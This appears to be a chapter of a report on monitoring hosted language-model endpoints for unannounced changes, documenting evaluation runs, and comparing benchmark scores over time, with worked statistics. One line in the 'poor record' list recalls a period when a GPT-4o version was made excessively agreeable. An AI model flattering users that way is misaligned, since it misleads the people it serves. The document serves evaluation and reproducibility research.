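Border inputs are specific to one model, so the evaluator may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which uses one fixed set of prompts for all models. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then measures the distance between the new lists and a baseline.

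An evaluator who ran a test every hour with a 5% threshold would get about 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Stability Monitor avoids this by accumulating evidence across tests with a statistical method that lets the user check the total at any time without raising the overall rate of false alarms. When the evidence is strong enough, it reports a change and starts a new baseline.

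In trials on the team's own server, the test needed only one check to detect a new model, a new version, different serving software or 8-bit compression. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the team compared several live providers of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no change, while almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December, the team contacted another provider, Parasail, after an alarm, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware because a machine had failed.

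In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their method asks a model to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models have persistent favourites, which differ from model to model. With five such questions and 250 requests, the method detected most swaps among 16 models, at an estimated cost of between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. The team designed it to catch resellers that substitute one model for another, which is a much larger change than a provider's routine repair.

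Tests for auditing resellers also have somewhat different aims from tests for evaluators. *KBF* (2026), another paper on auditing resellers, considers Model Equality Testing's sensitivity to changes in deployment a weakness. It is a weakness for a customer who wants to know whether a reseller supplies the right model, but it can be useful to an evaluator, because a change in deployment may also change a benchmark score.

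### OpenAI's system fingerprint

A provider could reduce the need for this testing by attaching a reliable identifier to each reply. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field appeared to be such an identifier. According to the documentation, this short code identified the backend configuration behind a reply, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six model names in groups of 100 requests, using the same account and settings throughout.

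| Model name | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

A lockfile entry for a snapshot would need a single code, but even the most consistent snapshot returned 37 different codes. An evaluator who recorded the code from one reply would probably have received a different one with the next request.

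An evaluator who collected enough codes could still have worked out which snapshot was behind an alias. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 codes with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to the August version. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface, the Responses API.

These results seem to conflict with the logprob study, which found no changes on any of its 19 OpenAI endpoints. Both studies included the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, but Chauvin and colleagues monitored it from June to December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis collected their codes the following spring.

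The studies also measured different things. The code relates to the provider's backend, and OpenAI has never documented exactly what makes it change. Two servers with different codes may give practically the same answers. If requests are spread over many slightly different servers every day, the average logprobs can also stay the same from one day to the next, even though individual replies come from different configurations. That daily mixture is then part of the normal variation in the logprob test's baseline. With a threshold of 12 standard deviations, the test would also have missed small shifts.

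Ristea and Mavroudis also argue that so much variation in configuration defeats tests that identify a model by its answers, but they compared only codes, not answers. The evidence on answers suggests otherwise, at least for this snapshot. Its logprobs showed no detectable shift in the second half of 2025, and Tschisgale and Wulff found no lasting change in its physics scores over three of the same months. OpenAI's backend most likely changes constantly, with little effect on a snapshot's average behaviour.

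### Interpreting an alarm

An alarm means that the answers have changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. New weights, a new chip, a hidden instruction and a different temperature can all produce the same p-value. In one of the 37 cases in the logprob study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because the provider, Chutes, had altered how the system converts tokens into text. An evaluator can learn more by asking the provider, as in the Parasail case, although most of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted gave no explanation.

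Detecting a change in the model also reveals little about whether its benchmark score has changed. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a programming test, and found that the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference. The most sensitive tests are the least informative about scores. The logprob test can detect a single step of further training, which is unlikely to change a score measurably. An evaluator who discarded old results after every detected change would throw away many that were still accurate.

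A model can also pass the test even though its benchmark score has changed, which may be more harmful than a false alarm. This can happen because the test covers only a few prompts. The prompt "x", for example, won't trigger a safety filter for biology questions, so a stricter filter could lower a biology score without affecting the logprobs. A test of just the first token can also miss a change that only shortens long answers.

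Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's router began misdirecting 0.8% of requests in August 2025, an evaluator sending 24 requests a day would have hit the fault about once every five days. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, Model Equality Testing flagged a difference hardly more often than it would have by chance.

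These tests also cannot prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to conceal a change. Proof would then require evidence from inside the provider's systems. The tests work best when the provider isn't trying to hide anything and just hasn't announced a routine update. Most of the documented changes to hosted models appear to be unannounced routine updates.

### A testing schedule

Which test to use depends on what the API returns. The last row of the table adapts a method that Miao and colleagues used to compare a reseller with an official endpoint. In the adapted version, an evaluator would compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This should detect a complete change of model but is untested for smaller updates.

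| What the API returns | Test | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | The prompt "x", one token | 24 a day |
| Text, with the first word visible | Five border inputs | 250 for the baseline, then 15 a day |
| Text after hidden reasoning | Five multiple-choice questions | 250 for the baseline and for each check |

The evaluator should start collecting test answers in the week of the first benchmark run. One day's answers give a baseline, but several days' answers also show how much the endpoint varies when nothing is known to have changed. An endpoint like DeepInfra's, whose answers differ from its earlier ones at almost every check, needs a higher threshold for flagging a change or more answers per check. Testing immediately before and after the benchmark also helps, since the model may be updated during a long run. The evaluator should save every raw reply, because a better test may appear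 later and nobody can collect the old answers again.

A daily check between benchmark runs is enough for most purposes. Its main advantage over a single check at the end is that it shows when the model changed, so the evaluator can look for a matching entry in the provider's changelog. An evaluator who only needs to compare two runs can skip the daily checks and test again on the day of the second run.

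The evaluator should compare the new answers with the original baseline as well as last week's. A system that changes a little each month could pass every week-to-week comparison and still differ greatly from the baseline by the end of the year. The logprob study compared only neighbouring periods of 24 replies, so its count of 37 would not include such gradual changes.

The threshold should depend on how often the evaluator tests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change. An evaluator who runs a benchmark twice a year can accept a delay of several days, and can therefore ignore a single unusual result and act only if the difference persists, for example for four days, as Chauvin and colleagues required in their border-input study.

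If an alarm persists, the evaluator should rerun as much of the benchmark as the budget allows and compare the results question by question, because the total score can hide changes on individual questions. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined announced version changes in commercial models, asking each question 50 times. Even where the total score rose, up to 8.3% of the questions had become reliably harder for the new version. On an instruction-following test, one version change lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under lenient marking, so most of the loss came from failures to match the required format exactly.

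If the rerun gives the same score within normal variation, the evaluator can keep the old result and note the date the system's behaviour changed. If the score has changed by more than that, the evaluator should treat the versions before and after that date as separate systems, even though the provider uses one name for both, and collect a new baseline for the later one.

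## Recording an evaluation so that others can trace it

Suppose an evaluator's daily checks show that a hosted model's behaviour changed on 10 June. The evaluator now has to separate existing scores into those from before and after that date, which requires having recorded the date of each run. An outside reader comparing two published scores needs those dates and much more information, but usually has only what the evaluators published.

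npm writes its lockfile without being asked. Evaluators have to assemble their nearest equivalent, the evaluation record, which is a file published with the score. Its entries are not all equally reliable. The evaluator holds the questions, the test code and the prompts, and can fix each of them with a hash. The model name and the settings are only requests, which the provider may or may not carry out. The name in the reply, the times and the errors are observations. A lockfile can do without this distinction because npm checks that the file it received is the one it asked for. In an evaluation record, the request and the reply need separate lines, since a single line would hide any difference between them.

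### What the evaluator can fix

Software practice carries over almost unchanged to the parts of a benchmark that the evaluator holds.

The dataset's revision and hash let a later reader check whether two runs used the same questions, which the benchmark's name alone doesn't show. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had no questions in common, although both followed the same HELM recipe. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different questions. The hash should therefore cover the questions actually asked, and the record should say if any were left out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI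 tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble.

The commit of the test code identifies how the model's answers were scored. Published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8 because of differences in the evaluation software. The name of a measure can also be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama 2 7B on the same text. Both come from the same total error, which one program divides by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

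Test code also depends on packages, and evaluators can pin their versions with a container, a packaged copy of the whole software environment. The container's digest is a hash of its contents, so a reader can use it to fetch the same environment and check that it matches.

The record should include the full prompts, though how much they matter depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compared how four popular evaluation libraries implement GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All four worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures with the open-weight model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. Scores from repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

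Agent benchmarks are much more sensitive to how they are run. An agent works through a task in many steps, using a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A record that leaves out the scaffold's version therefore omits one of the largest influences on the score.

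Time limits and retry rules can produce a finding by themselves. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) re-examined a study that had asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. An early version of the study reported that the models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were structurally inaccessible. Sarkar's own program had probably stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as connection failures. Sarkar withdrew the finding, but the cause remains unproven because the provider has since retired the models.

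### What the evaluator can only request

The requested model name and settings let a reader tell whether two evaluators asked for the same thing. The record should include settings left at their defaults, since a provider can change a default later.

A request is weak evidence of what the provider ran. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at three levels of reasoning effort through the OpenRouter gateway. When OpenRouter passed the requests to Amazon Bedrock, the setting didn't arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who had tested only the "high" level would have recorded "high" without knowing about the error. Saving the number of tokens in each reply gives later readers a partial check, because higher reasoning effort normally produces more tokens.

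Some providers also cut answers off below their advertised output limit, even when the request allows longer ones. The choice of API interface can affect scores too. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API rather than the older Chat Completions. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the Chat Completions format on tau-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service. Both companies are promoting their own interfaces, but the reported differences are large enough to justify recording the interface and the version of the client library.

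For open-weight models, the company serving the model can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and every model's score varied by provider. The causes included empty replies, cut-off replies and providers refusing further requests. Newer models fared worse than established ones. Epoch AI counted a question as failed if it still produced an error after three retries, so part of the gap between providers reflects how often they answered. It doesn't use this rule for its own published scores. Readers can tell failed requests from wrong answers only if the record counts them separately.

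### What the evaluator can only observe

The model name in the reply is the most useful observation to record. Batzner and colleagues have built a common format for evaluation results and a program that converts existing logs into it. The program starts with the requested name and replaces it if the replies contain a more specific one. In one of their examples, `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini` becomes `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. The evaluator should keep both names, because the returned one identifies a snapshot and the requested one shows that the call went through Microsoft's Azure service, which filters content by default.

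Recording the times of the first and last requests lets a reader check a provider's changelog or incident report for changes made during the run. A single date may be too coarse. In August 2025, for example, the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic's router misdirected varied greatly from hour to hour.

Other observations limit which changes could have gone unnoticed, including the region and provider that handled the requests, if the replies identify them; the results of tests for model changes before and after the run; and the number of errors, refusals and answers from substitute models. Where the provider doesn't disclose a detail, the entry should read "not reported", because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

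### One complete record

The record below describes the March run in which model A scored 71%. Both the run and its benchmark, "HarbourQA", are invented. HarbourQA has 500 short-answer questions, and a judge model marks the answers. Hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | HarbourQA, revision `a41c9e7`, all 500, file hash `7be2…` | Fixed |
| Test code | Commit `5d20f3b` | Fixed |
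| Environment | Container digest `c913…` | Fixed |
| Prompt | Full text attached, hash `02fd…`; no system prompt | Fixed |
| Failures | 10-minute limit, three retries; refusals and errors count as wrong | Fixed |
| Purpose | Final run, after one trial on 20 other questions | Fixed |
| Model | `model-a-2026-01-20`, from the developer's own API | Requested |
| Interface | Client library 4.2.0 | Requested |
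| Settings | Temperature 1, reasoning effort "high", limit of 32,000 tokens; dated copy of the defaults attached | Requested |
| Substitute models | Off | Requested |
| Model in replies | `model-a-2026-01-20` in all 499 replies | Observed |
| Time | 10 March 2026, 09:14 to 13:52 UTC | Observed |
| Region | Not reported | Observed |
| Length | 8,200 output tokens per question on average | Observed |
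| Failed requests | 3 refusals, 1 timeout | Observed |
| Change test | Five multiple-choice questions, 250 requests the day before and 250 after the run; p = 0.41 | Observed |
| Judge | Separate entry, below | – |
| Raw outputs | 499 replies, file hash `e60a…` | Observed |
| Score | 355 of 500, or 71.0%; standard error 2.0 points | Calculated |

A reader in 2028 could use this record to rerun the same questions with the same code on another model, even if model A is no longer available. They could also see that treating the four failed requests differently would change the score by less than a point. They would not know which chips ran the model or whether the provider had added hidden instructions.

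The "Purpose" line comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without the label, a reader can't tell whether the published score is the only attempt or the best of several.

### A poor record

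Many papers identify the model in a few words, such as "GPT-4o, accessed in 2025". That leaves at least these questions open:

- Did the evaluator use the ChatGPT app, OpenAI's API or Azure?
- Which version answered? Three dated snapshots of GPT-4o were in service, besides the aliases `gpt-4o` and `chatgpt-4o-latest`.
- If it was the app, did the run fall in the few days in April when OpenAI had made the model excessively agreeable?
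- Did the run take an afternoon, or did it stretch over months?
- What were the prompt, the temperature and the number of attempts per question?
- How many requests failed or met a refusal, and did those count as wrong answers?
- Who or what marked the answers?

A well-informed reader can sometimes narrow down which snapshot was used. If the evaluator wrote `gpt-4o` in a program, the replies probably came from the August 2024 snapshot. But the reader would have to work this out from forum posts and changelogs, when the evaluator could have copied the snapshot's name from any one of the replies.

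### Judges, simulated users and search tools

Some benchmarks depend on other AI systems. In SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, a judge model grades the answers, and in tau-bench a second model plays the customer. Epoch AI says the choice of this second model can affect the score substantially. An update to a hosted judge can also change scores while the tested model stays the same, so the evaluation record needs a separate entry for each of these systems, much as a lockfile lists the packages that other packages need.

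For the invented run, the judge's entry might read:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `judge-b-2025-11-04`, temperature 0 | Requested |
| Marking instructions | Full text attached, hash `91bb…` | Fixed |
| Model in replies | `judge-b-2025-11-04` in all 496 replies | Observed |
| Time | 10 March 2026, 14:05 to 14:31 UTC | Observed |
| Check against people | Same verdict as a human marker on 96 of 100 sampled answers | Observed |
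| Verdicts | 496 rows, file hash `4c7d…` | Observed |

The judge marked 496 answers because the three refusals and the timeout counted as wrong without needing to be judged. The human check follows the International Network's advice to validate a judge on a representative sample.

An experiment by Epoch AI shows why the entries should be separate. Epoch AI compared providers of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, on tau-bench, using the model as both the agent and the simulated customer. It switched providers for both roles at once, so a difference between two providers could come from a worse agent, a more confusing customer, or both.

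Search tools are harder to record because the web has no version number. An agent with web access may also find the benchmark's answers online, and Epoch AI points out that evaluators have to keep adding to their lists of blocked sites. A useful entry gives the search service, the dates, the list of blocked sites and the pages the tool returned. The same search would return different pages a year later, but a reader can use the saved pages to check whether the agent found the answers.

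### Why the raw outputs belong in the record

Sarkar's study measured how consistently eight open-weight models gave the same list of rules when asked repeatedly. It ran on a single commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 17 August, Sarkar queried the service again for all fifteen models named in the study, including some that had been tried and dropped. Ten were no longer available, including four of the eight in the main results, and the service returned an error with a retirement date for each.

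Nobody can run that study again as designed, but Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made new analyses possible without the models. In one of them, Sarkar compared the saved lists with the rules marked in the prompts to check whether consistent lists were also correct, which the original results couldn't show. Roughly one in five of the items that models had labelled as copied from the prompt matched nothing marked there. Sarkar had switched on the option to save outputs only partway through, so one of the eight models was missing from some of the later analyses.

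Raw outputs can also expose faults that scores alone don't show. When Batzner and colleagues compared their HELM reruns with the official records, they found that Pythia, an open-weight model, had official scores of zero on one reasoning test, and that the saved official answers were empty. In the rerun, the model produced answers and earned low but nonzero scores. A reader who saw only the official scores would have concluded that the model had failed every question, when its answers had apparently never been recorded.

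Later researchers can rescore an evaluation with a corrected script or a new judge only if the evaluator saved each answer as the model returned it, rather than just the extracted letter or a mark of "correct".

Replies may contain personal data, and publishing a benchmark's questions with good answers makes it likely that future models will train on them. For either reason, an evaluator can keep the file private and publish only its hash and number of rows, which Batzner and colleagues' format allows. Outsiders can't inspect the answers using the hash, but if the evaluator later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published.

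### What existing guidelines ask for

Evaluators can draw this list from existing documents. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what researchers must report from what they should report. The International Network's document, written on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators. *Every Eval Ever* defines a file format, and the database rejects any file that lacks a required entry.

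| Item | Baltes and colleagues | International Network | *Every Eval Ever* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Must | Should | Model name required |
| Provider | Should | Should | Optional |
| Date of the run | Must | Not in its list of items to record | Optional |
| Settings | Must, if the researcher set them; should, if left at default | Should | Optional |
| Raw outputs | Should, for most kinds of study | Should | Optional |
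| Judge | Must report its configuration | Should keep its logs | Optional |

The format's weak point is that it requires the time a record was created but leaves the time the evaluation ran optional. That makes sense for a database that also collects old leaderboards, whose run dates may be unknown. For a hosted model, though, the run date is the one that readers can match to a changelog.

Baltes and colleagues give an example statement for an invented study. It names a GPT-4 version, the Azure service, the temperature and other settings, the date and an OpenAI system fingerprint. The fingerprint adds little, since even a fixed snapshot returned dozens of different fingerprints, and Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can go back to an earlier one.

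Medical researchers have their own reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network says its own document builds on the draft.

Software can fill in much of the record automatically. According to Batzner and colleagues, a log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program, holds the dataset, the requested model, package versions, settings, start time and a trace of every question. The widely used lm-evaluation-harness saves its own version number, the date and the settings for each task, but it saves individual answers only if the evaluator switches on sample logging. That default will probably affect how often evaluators keep the answers, just as defaults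 affected the use of lockfiles.

Records also need a rule for corrections. In the *Every Eval Ever* database, nobody may edit a record after acceptance. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and a note on the old record points to the new one. This rule protects anyone who has already cited the old record, and it resembles npm's ban on publishing different code under a used version number.

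### How often researchers comply

The most direct evidence on missing records comes from research on using language models in software engineering, a field familiar with lockfiles. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Eight papers named no model and used phrases such as "LLM-based". Only 29 gave the temperature, while 50 reported their prompts.

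Of the 85 papers, 18 used OpenAI's models and had published code and data that looked complete. Ten of these packages lacked the exact model version. The team managed to run five of the studies, repeating each up to 30 times within a budget of $500. Two of the five reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce.

One of the three had measured how well GPT-4 translates programs between programming languages, and reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python. In 15 new runs, the rate was around 52% and never exceeded 56%. The original paper did not specify which GPT-4 snapshot it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose the one from June 2023. They also had to rebuild the software environment. The gap of 28 points could come from a different snapshot, the rebuilt environment or an error in the original work, and the published details aren't enough to tell which.

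In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked a larger set of 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They counted a versioning fault when a paper and its files left the version of a dataset, model or software package unclear, for example by requesting "latest". They found such faults in 206 papers (32.2%). The share was 39.0% in 2024 and 40.8% in 2025.

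These figures overstate how often the model's own version was missing, because they also count papers that only left a Python package unpinned. The rise over time is also uncertain, because the papers from the last two years came mostly from three top conferences, while the earlier ones came from a broader mix of journals, conferences and preprints.

Peer review of code and data does not reliably prevent versioning faults. Some conferences award badges to papers whose code and data reviewers can obtain or run. Half of the 34 badged papers from 2025 still had a versioning fault. A reviewer who runs the code successfully in the month of submission has no reason to notice that it requests an alias.

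Leaderboards and papers in general seem to do no better. The *Every Eval Ever* database held about 230,000 results in May 2026, and in 98% of them the provider or platform was missing or marked as unknown. With each of the 31 source formats weighted equally, only 23% of results gave a temperature. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing preprints, so some of the missing details may be in the papers but not the database.

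### What a record can do without the model

One objection to this work is that an evaluation record can't bring back a retired model, whereas a lockfile is valuable because npm can use it to fetch the same packages again. Angermeir and colleagues' reruns seem to support the objection, since they found no sign that papers naming an exact model version reproduced any better. With only five studies to compare, they were unlikely to detect a difference. But even a perfect record wouldn't have helped with the parts of those studies that used models OpenAI had already withdrawn.

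The record does only the first of a lockfile's three jobs, which is to state what the evaluator used. That is still enough to show that some comparisons are unsupported. Suppose models A and B score three points apart, and B's September record lists a newer judge than A's March record. A reader can then see, without access to any of the models, that the gap may come from the judge. If both records had read only "scored by an AI judge", the reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

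A record also makes it easier to find out why a replication failed. If Angermeir and colleagues had had the exact snapshot, the environment and the raw answers from the GPT-4 translation study, they could have ruled out some possible causes and might have found the actual one by comparing the old answers with the new.

Evaluators cannot document the serving stack themselves. Buyers of finished software have a similar problem, and some now ask the supplier for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the program's components. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models and datasets. A provider could publish such a list for each configuration it serves, with hashes for the weights and the inference program, and attach the list's identifier to every reply. Outsiders would have to trust that the list was accurate. But an evaluator who recorded the identifier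 could check six months later whether the provider had declared a change by comparing identifiers, instead of sending 250 requests and running a statistical test.

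## Comparing scores taken at different times

An evaluator who tested model A in March and model B in September can use the two evaluation records to check that both runs had the same questions, prompts and marking. The records can't show whether A would still get its March score in September. To find out, the evaluator has to rerun either A or another model that serves as a check on the test.

### Deciding whether two scores can share a table

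The evaluator can work through these steps in order:

1. Compare the questions, prompts, agent software and scoring in the two records. If the scorer has changed, mark both sets of saved answers again with the same scorer. If only some questions match, compare the models on those. If a difference can't be removed in this way, put the scores in separate tables.
2. Check whether the provider still offers the old snapshot. If so, rerun it and put the new result next to B's.
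3. If the old model is gone or too expensive to rerun, use a model that can't have changed to check the test setup, and read the provider's changelog for the months in between.
4. If no rerun of any kind is possible, quote the old score with its date and don't rank it against the new one.

Comparing only the prompts that two models share can be enough to explain a gap in their scores. In Sarkar's study of how consistently models repeat their own answers, one MiniMax model scored 0.96 and another 0.70. Only two prompts had usable results from both models, and both models scored 1.00 on each, so the gap came from the prompts they didn't share.

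Two scores for the same model version can also differ when they are taken close together in time. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the same version 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, but couldn't identify which ones because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. If a later model had scored 60% in Epoch AI's test, it would have looked worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when compared with Anthropic's figure, but better when compared with Epoch AI's.

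### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run both models in the same period, with requests interleaved | Changes to the old model or the test since March | A temporary fault at one provider |
| Rerun the old model as a control after testing the new one | Large changes since March | What caused any change; faults during only one of the runs |
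| Rerun an open-weight model with fixed weights and software | Most changes in the test setup | Changes to the old hosted model |
| Quote the old score with its date | Nothing | Everything above |

To interleave requests, the evaluator's program sends each question to both models within a few minutes, taking the questions in random order and varying which model goes first. If the judge model changes halfway through, or the evaluator's network slows down in the afternoon, both models are affected. A fault at one model's provider still affects only that model. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, interleaving would not have protected a Claude model's score, but spreading the run over several days would have reduced the effect of one bad hour.

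Rerunning the old model afterwards is easier to organise because the evaluator can decide to do it once B's score is known. It also helps the evaluator judge other old scores. If A drops five points, the cause may be a change in the test setup, which would put every other March score in doubt. If A's score holds, the setup is probably sound, but another provider's model could still have changed.

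When A is no longer available, an evaluator can use an open-weight model to check whether the test has changed. The evaluator downloads the weights, pins the software versions and runs the model on both dates. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed, because the model is the same. This check misses problems that affect only A, such as a new client library that cuts off A's long answers.

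Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, uses this kind of control to compare companies that host the same open-weight model. It runs the published weights on its own machines and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of that reference. For the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists most of what a lockfile for a served model would need: the revision of the weights, the hash of the software container, the type and number of chips, the numerical precision and the launch settings. Artificial Analysis dates each result and describes it as a snapshot, because a host can change its service afterwards.

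The same reference model could link scores from two dates, provided the test also stayed fixed. In version 1.1 of this index, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two questions in a 25-question test and updated the judge. An evaluator comparing results from before and after that change would have to rerun the reference model, or at least regrade its saved answers.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. On a benchmark of 500 questions, model A answered 360 correctly in March (72.0%) and model B answered 380 correctly in September (76.0%), so B leads by 4.0 points.

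The standard error of a score shows how much it would typically vary if the evaluator drew another 500 questions of the same kind. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives standard errors of 2.0 points for A and 1.9 for B. The standard error of the gap is √(2.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.8 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.4 points. With a gap of 4.0 points, the data are compatible with B being anywhere from 1.4 points worse than A to 9.4 points better.

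The evaluator reruns model A in September, and it answers 350 questions correctly. Because both models answered the same questions in the same month, the evaluator can sort the questions by which model got them right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| A wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

Only the 110 questions on which the models differ affect the gap. B alone was right on 70 and A alone on 40, so B leads by 30 questions, or 6.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from these question-by-question differences. With *b* questions that only B got right and *a* that only A got right, it is approximately

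√( [(*a* + *b*)/*n* − ((*b* − *a*)/*n*)²] / *n* ) = √( [0.22 − 0.0036] / 500 ) = 2.1 points.

The gap is then 6.0 points, give or take 4.1, which is enough to conclude that B is better on this kind of question.

Pairing made the margin smaller because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The evaluator could have paired B's answers with A's saved answers from March, without rerunning A. But the margin accounts only for chance, so even a small margin would not separate the difference between the models from any change in A or in the test over the six months.

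Results from Android Bench, Google's benchmark of Android programming, show how much pairing can help. Its *Leaderboard Archive* (Android Developers, 2026) gives results for each task. In the November 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40.0% of its attempts at 30 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37.3%. Their separate 95% ranges, 24 to 56 and 22 to 52, imply a margin of about 22 points on the difference. Pairing the results by task cuts that margin to about 12 points without any new runs, though the 2.7-point gap is still far too small to show which model is better.

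*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the total scores. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the invented example, the rule gives 2.0 points, close to the 2.1 from the full calculation. The rule comes from benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong, and it doesn't cover changes in a model between two dates.

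### Has model A changed?

The evaluator can also use the rerun to compare A with its own March results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A now misses 30 questions it got right in March and gets 20 right that it missed then. The same formula gives a change of −2.0 points, give or take 2.8. If A hadn't changed and each of those 50 questions was equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five.

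This is weak evidence of a change, but it doesn't show that A stayed the same. The range is −4.8 to +0.8 points, so A may have lost almost five points, more than B's original lead.

To show that A is unchanged for practical purposes, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a change would matter. If a one-point change would matter, the whole range must lie between −1 and +1. Here the range extends beyond those limits, so the evaluator should publish A's September score next to B's and keep the March score as an earlier result, labelled with its date.

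Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For a single run of one model on each date, it simplifies to approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *d*²,

where *f* is the share of questions that flip between right and wrong from one run to the other, and *d* is the shift to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If 10% of answers flip, detecting a one-point shift takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 7,800 questions.

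| Shift to detect | Questions needed if 10% flip | Questions needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 490 | 980 |

A 500-question benchmark can detect a four-point shift reasonably well but will usually miss a one-point shift. Many well-known benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, are smaller. The version of Terminal-Bench that Artificial Analysis uses to test agents has only 66 tasks.

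The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If a reading test asks ten questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all ten wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups on DROP, a test of this kind, tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can treat related questions as a group and estimates how many questions a comparison needs.

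### Why the evaluator needs a same-day rerun

In the invented example, 50 of A's 500 answers (10%) flipped between March and September. Some of those flips may reflect a real change in A. To find out how often A's answers flip without such a change, the evaluator has to run A twice in September.

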